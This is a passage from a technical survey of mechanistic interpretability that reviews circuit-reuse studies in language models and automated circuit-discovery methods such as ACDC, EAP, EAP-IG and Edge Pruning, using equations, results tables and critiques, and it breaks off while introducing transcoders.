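To tell these explanations apart, they used six tasks, some of them unrelated: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every head and MLP sublayer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit was the set of components that were in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the prompts.

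Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if it covers most of what matters on each individual prompt. They call it specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after zero-ablating the circuit of task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as nodes, and with two methods of estimating importance, called EAP-IG and RelP.

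| Nodes | Median share of a prompt's circuit covered (EAP-IG / RelP) | Average specificity gap in percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP sublayers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. When circuits are found with EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for a different task hurts performance about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few of the neurons that matter on one prompt also matter on most others. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

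Part of the overlap between component circuits comes from how the researchers chose them. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP sublayers, so the top 10 per cent is 24 components. Under EAP-IG, over 93 per cent of the circuits' components were MLP sublayers. If all 24 were MLP sublayers, any two circuits would share at least 22 components, even for unrelated tasks. The problem is smaller in the Llama and Qwen models, where two tasks' circuits shared 45 to 49 per cent of their combined components, compared with about 5 per cent for two random selections of 10 per cent of a model's components.

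The choice of method also affects which components appear in a circuit. On the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared 23 per cent of their combined components on average, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Some of the apparent reuse may therefore reflect what EAP-IG tends to select.

Li and Subramani also ablated the shared and unshared parts of each pair of circuits separately, this time using only components that were in the circuit for every prompt. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found in only one task's circuit generally harmed the other task at least as much as that one. Addition was again the exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95 per cent of its accuracy but 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks.

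In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP sublayers and three heads. One of the three heads, head 10 in layer 4, is an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on the start of the text, as induction heads do when they find no match. From the last position, 76 per cent of its attention went to the start-of-text token and 10 per cent to the body of the prompt.

The other two heads look more useful. Head 18 in layer 15 gave 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, including 47 per cent to the names in name completion and 34 per cent to the digits in addition. Head 21 in layer 9 attended to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks more than about 90 per cent of heads did. Li and Subramani looked only at attention, with 16 prompts per task, so we don't know what either head writes to the residual stream. The attention sink shows that a head can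 belong to six circuits without doing anything specific to any of the six tasks. The 78 per cent overlap in GPT-2 Medium is therefore weak evidence for a shared algorithm, unless ablating the same heads leaves performance on unrelated tasks intact.

Consistency is also a poor sign that a model has learned a task. Li and Subramani measured it in OLMo-2-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, by requiring components to recur on 95 per cent of prompts. Consistency was highest, at 44 to 67 per cent, in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens. It later fell to 26 per cent or less and stayed there until the final training stage. Yet the model performed near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks for most of training.

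### A circuit for judging text

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five evaluation tasks, such as judging a sentence's grammar or a review's sentiment. For each task, they traced one circuit for giving a score from 1 to 5 and another for choosing a category. The components common to both circuits lay mostly in the middle and late layers, and the tasks shared many of these components.

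They then zero-ablated these common components, which left the models unable to judge text, and tested whether the models could still answer factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score on clinical questions fell from 76 to 47 per cent. Ablating the same number of random MLP sublayers lowered it to 22 per cent, so the judging circuit seems less important for factual knowledge than other parts of the model. Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 79 to 18 per cent when the common components were ablated, but only to 56 per cent after random ablation.

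Feldhus and colleagues conclude that judging is a separate module in every model except Gemma-3-12B. Their comparison probably overstates how separate the circuit is, because they drew the random components from anywhere else in the model without matching them by layer. Early MLP sublayers can be unusually important, as the first one is in GPT-2 small. A 29-point loss on clinical questions is also large if judging is a separate module.

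The two largest models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, used largely the same components across tasks, but the edges between those components overlapped less. The researchers attribute this to several equivalent pathways. If they are right, a list of edges will be a less stable description of a circuit as models grow.

### After conversion to a diffusion model

Further training can change a circuit without changing the model's architecture. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, and the diffusion models made from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. The diffusion models can use text on both sides of a gap because they fill in masked tokens over several steps.

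Two of the four tasks, name completion and greater-than, depend only on earlier text. The other two, Countdown and infilling, depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it supplies a missing phrase. The researchers kept the 1,000 edges with the highest importance scores in each model, using 500 prompts that both versions answered correctly. They report the overlap as a Jaccard index $J$, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both sets. Two sets of 1,000 edges share $2000J/(1+J)$ edges. They also calculated the average layer, weighted by importance.

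| Task | Edges shared, Qwen pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Edges shared, LLaMA pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves or only modestly changes the circuits for the first two tasks, and reorganises the others. The shifts in the circuits' average layer support this conclusion, since Countdown and infilling moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs, while name completion moved slightly later. The edges support it less well, because even name completion kept no more than a third of its top edges, and in the Qwen pair infilling kept more than name completion did.

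The Countdown result also covers only the problems that both versions solved, which were a fifth of the total. Conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way the model generates text, so the comparison can't show which change moved the computation to earlier layers.

### Learning labels from examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a harder behaviour in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. For example, complaints might be labelled "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo". The model must then label a new sentence. It can't have memorised the answer, because the labels mean nothing outside the prompt.

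In Qwen3-4B, the algorithm has four main steps:

1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend back to the preceding sentence and write its class into the residual stream, which already contains the label's identity.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in later layers, which the paper calls readers, match this class against the recorded ones and copy the labels that fit.
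4. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, suppress the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

The readers use K-composition, as induction heads do, but they match the class of a sentence instead of a single token. Olsson and colleagues proposed that looser forms of induction could explain in-context learning, and the readers are a detailed example of one such form. The example is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads, because a reader can only copy an answer that is already in the prompt. In a task such as giving a word's opposite, the answer usually isn't there.

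Two swaps show that the recorded class affects the readers' keys and the label affects their values. Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt lowered the margin by 7.18 nats. Patching only the values of eight strong readers at the labels lowered it by 2.16, while patching their keys raised it by 0.56. The researchers then kept the labels and replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class. With this swap, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55, and patching the values raised it by 0.10.

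The readers also have to avoid copying labels when the prompt doesn't establish a pattern. If no label has occurred twice, they put most of their attention on the first token. A repeated label produces a signal that lowers the first token's attention score. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the new sentence's class. Let a matching label score $L$, a non-matching one 0 and the first token $S$, and let $R$ be the total contribution of all other positions to the softmax denominator. The attention on matching labels is then

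$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + R + e^{S}} .$$

With $N=4$, $n=2$, $L=2$, $R=1$ and $S=4$, the matching labels receive 20 per cent of the attention. Lowering $S$ to 1 raises their share to 72 per cent. A drop of 3 is realistic, because adding the repetition signal in three of the strongest readers lowered the first token's score by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels.

With values fitted to prompts of twelve examples, the formula also predicted attention on prompts with one example per class to within 0.07 for the median head, but the median error rose to 0.15 on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why a head's total attention to matching labels stays nearly constant on longer prompts.

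### Why 189 heads outdo the whole model

To test whether the named heads are sufficient, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position with their outputs on a similar prompt. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, and the original circuit had 79. They later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words. The margins below are calculated from the differences they reported.

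| Heads kept at the last position | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of either size | about −0.1 | about 0.2 |

Gao and Gao put the share of the margin kept by the 79 heads at about 60 per cent, although the first column gives 49. The 189-head circuit has more than twice the full model's margin because many of the late heads it omits reduce that margin. The larger circuit is worse by Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion, because its margin for "foo" labels differs from the full model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit. This result shows that the named heads can produce the answer, but not that they account for the model's confidence.

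The test also leaves every earlier position intact, including the labels where the model records the classes. The evidence for that recording step comes from the swaps.

The same roles appear in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but in different heads and in different proportions. Neither model has two heads that perform most of the classification of the new sentence. Llama is also much more likely to copy when no label repeats, and gives a label on 67 per cent of such prompts, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen.

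Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and the repetition signal in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also used ordinary words as labels and swapped their meanings, so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". The margin for the label that followed the examples was −0.03 in the smallest model and 1.05 in the largest. Since every size has the same kinds of heads, the improvement seems to come from changes in their relative strength. The brakes suppressed word meanings more as this margin increased, but that is a correlation across only four models.

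The circuit also largely survived instruction tuning. Using ordinary words as labels, Gao and Gao split the margin into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the words' meanings. In the instruction-tuned version, the 189 heads from the base model kept 79 per cent of the part that follows the examples, while a random set of heads kept none of it.

Only a quarter to a third of the repetition signal's effect on Qwen's answer passes through the twenty main readers' queries, and the researchers haven't identified the routes for the rest. When they removed seventeen of these readers and amplified the other three, the margin recovered only partly, so the removed heads must contribute more than extra strength. The researchers had expected a few amplified readers to replace the others, because a single reader can already distinguish the classes but its output is too weak.

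### Keeping track of what is in a box

Tang and colleagues tested whether a model doing their box task updates the contents of the boxes after each instruction, which would be the obvious algorithm. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations.

In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted whether a mentioned object was in the queried box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. They predicted which box each object was in with less than 30 per cent accuracy. If the model applied the instructions one layer at a time, the contents before the latest instructions should become readable in earlier layers than the final contents, but they didn't. Linear probes can miss information in a more complicated form, but the results suggest that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question.

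One circuit handles objects in the opening description and another handles objects added later, but both use interchangeable subspaces of the residual stream to pass on an object's position in the text. Patching the directions that carried position for one kind of object worked just as well for the other kind. Here, one model uses the same algorithm in both circuits, even where the heads differ.

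The model handles removing an object differently, by marking the object's token as removed. This makes it less likely to name the object later, whichever box the question is about. Erasing the mark at the object's token in early layers brought the object back into the answer. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect, although probes could read it more accurately there than at the object's token, so the model evidently doesn't use all the information a probe can find.

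In the original dataset, no object appears in two boxes, so the model can ignore the box and still answer correctly. Tang and colleagues predicted that ignoring the box would fail on three new kinds of prompt, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Instruction and question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
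| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has one, then ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0, then ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

This strongly supports the proposed mechanism in CodeLlama, because the researchers predicted errors that the existing tests couldn't reveal. Erasing the mark corrected 66 and 73 per cent of the failures in the first two cases, but only 24 per cent in the third, where the model must also account for the order of the instructions. The 70-billion-parameter model almost never fails in the third case, so it must be able to override the mark or use that order.

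Tang and colleagues couldn't find the heads that turn the mark into a lower logit. Patching works best when a component adds a recognisable signal, but a successful removal leaves a word out of the answer. They also found signs of a second mechanism that does take the box into account, but it was too weak to prevent these errors in the models they tested.

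## Can a program find circuits automatically?

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads for name completion through many rounds of patching, deciding after each round what to test next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that most circuit studies follow the same three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then choose what counts as a node, and finally patch away connections until only the necessary ones remain. Programs can now do the third step, but people still have to do the first two and work out what the remaining components compute.

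### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a program by Conmy and colleagues, takes a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ to compare the next-token probabilities of the full model $G$ with those of a shrinking subgraph $H$.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts, save all activations, and let $H$ be the whole graph.
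2. Go through the nodes in order, from the output back to the embedding.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace an edge's contribution with its corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Remove the edge $e$ permanently if $D(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{e\}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.
5. Return the edges that remain after the last node.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

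ACDC tests each edge with its earlier removals still in place, which helps with OR structures, where either of two edges is enough. It removes the first edge it visits, then keeps the second because it is now needed. The search order determines which edge remains, and Conmy and colleagues saw the order change the result in one experiment.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. If 30,000 removals each raise it by 0.0001 nats, every one passes a threshold of 0.001 nats, yet the final circuit's divergence from the model is 3 nats. The finished circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test.

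ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. In the name-completion task, it didn't recover the negative name movers with the logit difference as its metric, and with the divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Settings also mattered on two small models compiled with Tracr, where ACDC performed poorly with corrupted activations but found the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros.

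The larger problem is time, because ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Even at ten runs a second, testing the 3.88 million edges of CodeLlama-13B on a single batch of prompts would take four and a half days.

### Scoring every edge from one gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge without actually patching any of them. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt. The input $x_v$ is a sum, so patching this edge changes it to $x_v + (z'_u - z_u)$. If $L$ is the loss, or the metric with its sign reversed, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

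$$L\big(x_v + (z'_u - z_u)\big) - L(x_v) \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{x_v} L .$$

The right-hand side is the edge's score. The method takes so little compute because the first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 inputs that receive from them, counting each head's queries, keys and values separately. One clean and one corrupted run supply all the differences, and one backward pass through the clean run supplies all the gradients. Each of the 32,491 scores is then a dot product, and the program keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

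*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with published circuits. EAP recovered the published edges better on two, and ACDC did better on the third.

This is surprising because the estimates were poor. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, the EAP scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. A rough score can still rank most of the important edges near the top. The comparison treats the published circuits as correct, although Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits people find are imperfect. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results on the documentation task.

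### When the gradient is almost zero

A linear estimate fails badly if the curve is flat at the clean prompt and steep further away, as it is for a saturated softmax. With two possible answers and a logit difference of $x$, the probability of the correct answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and its slope is $p(1-p)$.

Suppose one edge carries everything that distinguishes the two prompts, and patching it lowers $x$ from 8 to −2. The probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.119. But the slope at $x=8$ is only 0.0003, so EAP predicts hardly any change. Averaging the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted values gives a much better estimate.

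| Method | Slope | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.0003, at $x=8$ | −0.003 |
| Average of five points | 0.0751, at $x=0, 2, 4, 6, 8$ | −0.751 |
| Actual patching | not needed | −0.880 |

Measuring the logit difference instead of the probability avoids this problem at the output, but attention weights also pass through a softmax. If a head already puts 99.97 per cent of its attention on one token, small changes to its queries and keys barely change its attention weights, so EAP can underestimate the importance of the edges that made the head attend there.

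In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues take the average along a path of blended inputs. They call the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which input words matter. With $s$ and $s'$ for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right).$$

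The paper uses $m=5$, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many edges the model has. EAP-IG blends at the embeddings and not at each edge, so its score is still an approximation. A related method blends the output of every component instead, but it is slower and performs about as well.

Blending also solves a problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and EAP scores every edge zero. On a blended prompt, the gradient generally isn't zero.

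Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The difference was greatest for subject-verb agreement and for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". For agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP sublayer too low, and many of the heads it selected had no input from the rest of the circuit.

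On name completion, by contrast, the circuits found by both methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching scores quickly passed 80 per cent. EAP-IG doesn't consistently estimate the size of each edge's effect more accurately than EAP, but it agrees better with patching on which few dozen edges matter most, and those edges largely determine how faithful a small circuit is.

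These experiments are also evidence against judging a program by how much the circuits it finds overlap with known ones. The nodes of the circuits for word categories and for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

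### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others stayed in place. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, instead learns which edges work well together. It gives every edge from $j$ to $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 and feeds component $i$ the input

$$\sum_j \Big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \Big),$$

where $y_j$ is the current output of component $j$ and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. The algorithm works as follows:

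1. Freeze the model's weights and start with almost all edges present.
2. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.
3. Gradually increase a penalty that pushes the masks towards a chosen level of sparsity.
4. Round every mask to 0 or 1 and test the resulting circuit on new prompts.

Rounding could ruin a circuit that relied on edges with masks between 0 and 1. To prevent this, Bhaskar and colleagues add noise to the masks during training, stretch their range to [−0.1, 1.1], and clip the results to [0, 1], so many masks are already exactly 0 or 1 before rounding. They also had to add a mask for each component's whole output, because it was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone.

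Because different components now receive different mixtures, the model can't keep a single residual stream. It has to store every component's output separately, which takes much more memory.

On name completion with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method to reach the same faithfulness. On simpler tasks, its advantage was mostly limited to very sparse circuits. It also found the exact circuits in the two compiled models. Edge Pruning trains on the same divergence the researchers used to measure faithfulness, which gives it some advantage over EAP. But they tested all methods on separate prompts, so memorising the training prompts can't explain the result.

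Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 graphics processors. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions, given either an instruction or worked examples. In each setting, a circuit of roughly 1,550 edges, about 0.04 per cent of the total, matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7 per cent of the smaller one's edges, and each circuit worked well in the other's setting. This transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap is.

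### What the extra cost buys

| Method | Cost for one behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One run per edge, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small | 68 edges for greater-than, all in the published circuit, but it tends to miss negative heads |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Better than ACDC at recovering published edges on two of three tasks, but unfaithful on subject-verb agreement below 1,000 edges |
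| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | At least as faithful as EAP on six tasks, but only about 60% on name completion |
| Edge Pruning | A training run, with extra memory for every component's output | 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method on many-template name completion |

These results come from different prompts, metrics and circuit sizes, so they don't give a strict ranking. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on the same tasks across many circuit sizes. It scores separately how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the model. A circuit with 140 per cent of the model's logit difference does well on the first score and badly on the second. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks located circuits best. That fits the results above and makes EAP-IG a sensible baseline for newer programs,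 because it takes little compute and requires no mask training.

### Edges at particular tokens

All four methods, as described so far, include an edge at every token or not at all. In name completion, a duplicate-token head matters at the second "John", but its output at other tokens may be irrelevant. A circuit that doesn't distinguish between positions has to include that output at every token.

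Adding an edge's scores across positions can also hide its importance. If an edge scores +0.4 at the second "John" and −0.3 at "to", the total is only 0.1, and the program may discard the edge even though it matters at both positions.

Giving each token its own copy of the edges solves this, but a 15-token prompt then has about 487,000 edges in GPT-2 small. It also works only if the tokens line up across prompts. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay and colleagues (2025) extend EAP to distinguish between positions. They handle prompts of different lengths by grouping tokens into spans that have the same role in each prompt, such as the subject. Their circuits offered a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignore position. The spans still have to be defined, but Haklay and colleagues show that a language model can do this.

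### Reusing what one search has learned

The methods above start again for every behaviour. Khadka's MechRL trains one program by reinforcement learning to find circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges. At each step, the program can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, remove all the edges that leave one component, or stop. Its reward is the increase in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f),$$

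where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ the circuit's faithfulness, $\tau$ now the required faithfulness, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. With a large $\lambda$, removing edges pays off only as long as the circuit stays faithful enough.

Khadka trained the program on four variants each of name completion, greater-than and Python documentation, then applied it to seven new behaviours. Without further training, it returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. A short training run on each behaviour reduced the circuits to 290 to 700 edges, with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995.

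The program has therefore learned something it can reuse, but Khadka concedes that the simpler approach of searching separately for each behaviour finds smaller circuits with less computation. MechRL still needs an EAP-IG ranking for every new behaviour. Its circuits usually contained most or all of the heads named in earlier studies, but that is weak evidence when a circuit has several hundred edges and the model has only 144 heads.

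Tan and colleagues take a different approach to reuse. They train a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Their argument for using the graph's structure starts from what EAP leaves out. If patching two edges changes the same component's input by small amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

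$$\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2,$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the metric. No score that treats edges independently can include this term.

Training such a network requires models whose circuits are known. The researchers used small transformers that others had trained to follow given programs, and added eight more. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. The median AUROC on 16 unseen cases was 0.946. The median fell only to 0.926 when no information passed between edges, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges. A second method, which learns a separate mask for each case, reached 0.950 without training on other cases.

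The gain from the graph is small for a sample of 16 cases, half of which scored between 0.841 and 0.980. Tan and colleagues claim only that their new methods are competitive with existing ones, and they haven't yet tested the new methods on ordinary language models.

### Masking weights as well as edges

DiscoGP learns masks for individual weights and edges together. It trains the masks so that the circuit reproduces the model's answers and stays small, while the rest of the model performs at chance. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied it to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, and to untrained, randomly initialised versions of both. The table gives test accuracy for recognising 15 vowels and 24 consonants.

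| Model | Vowels, HuBERT | Vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Consonants, HuBERT | Consonants, Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no masks | 79.8% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 48.1% |
| Pretrained, with masks | 89.2% | 85.6% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| Random, with masks | 77.3% | 74.3% | 57.4% | 57.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the masks find real structure, because pretrained models do better than random ones. The gap shows that pretraining helps, but the last row shows that choosing weights can create a working classifier where no circuit existed. In Wav2Vec 2.0, this classifier beat the whole pretrained model. For detecting faked speech, the masked random version scored 89 per cent and the masked pretrained version 88.7 per cent.

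Learning the masks therefore partly trains the model, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence of a better explanation. Conmy and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem with an older mask-learning method, which could also improve the score of a network whose weights they had reset. Tests of mask-learning methods should always include a control like this, and the useful result is the difference between the original network's score and the control's.

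### Finding groups of heads without a task

An approach that takes less computation is to find heads that are active together and examine their function later. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same prompts, then ablated one group in each model and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, ablating the group did more damage than ablating the random sets. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping was statistically clear, but ablating the heads improved the model's predictions.

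In one of these successful cases, ablating five first-layer heads of OLMo 1B raised the loss on repeated random tokens from 9.47 to 11.33 nats. But the intact model got only 1 per cent of these prompts right, so we can't learn much about the task from this increase. Xu also used known head types to choose the number of groups and which group to test, so the search still relied partly on labels.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ranks heads by how many different directions their output takes across prompts, added up over training. In a model with 51 million parameters, the ranking identified four heads whose ablation lowered accuracy on a retrieval task from about 96 to 20 per cent. Ablating four random heads in the same layer did not change accuracy. In larger models, the ranking put general-purpose heads first, so the method needed a second step to check what each head attends to.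 Xu presents the ranking as a quick filter to use before methods such as ACDC.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Most of these programs average an edge's importance over all the prompts and return one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts don't share a mechanism. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box.

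| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit has high faithfulness on both tasks, although the separate circuits for addition and boxes clearly differ. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

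The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with different sentence structures or more names, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. They counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the expected noise as a failure, so the differences in some of the 86 pairs may be minor. Other differences are clearly large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

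Their remedy adds one step to the usual procedure:

1. Compute the edge scores for each prompt separately, without averaging them.
2. Group prompts with similar scores.
3. Run an existing method, such as EAP-IG, on each group.

Across the four tasks and three models, the method produced groups of prompts whose circuits had different patterns of faithfulness, without labels for the variants. Grouping is better than a single average for detecting differences between prompts, but it doesn't make the edge scores more accurate. Any error in EAP-IG affects both the grouping and the circuits. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about separate mechanisms, which researchers still have to test by intervening on the model.

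## What changes when the nodes are learned features?

People decide what the nodes are before a search program selects edges between them. Whole heads and MLP sublayers can be too coarse as nodes. The same MLP sublayers can belong to circuits for quite different tasks, as in Llama-3.2-3B, so a sublayer's presence in a circuit is weak evidence of what it does there. Several components can also share one job, like the three name movers in GPT-2 small.

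Many researchers therefore use features as nodes. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents an interpretable property of the text, such as "this is a Polish surname". Researchers find features by training a second, simpler network on the model's activations. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire questioned the need for this in October 2026, arguing that most neurons already have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpreting neurons this way can guarantee a complete picture.

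### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model, converts it into a long list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the autoencoder multiplies by that activation and adds to the output. Training reduces the error in $\hat x$ and penalises the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

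An autoencoder describes what the stream contains at one point, but not how an MLP sublayer computes one feature from another. Its features typically combine many neurons, so thousands of nonlinearities can lie between a feature before the sublayer and a feature after it. Patching can measure the connection on a particular text, but this leaves open what activates the later feature on other texts. In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. English surnames might also activate that later feature, and the Polish feature might not activate it on other texts.

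Their solution is the transcoder, which has the same architecture as the autoencoder but a different target. It receives the MLP sublayer's input and learns to reproduce the sublayer's output, by minimising

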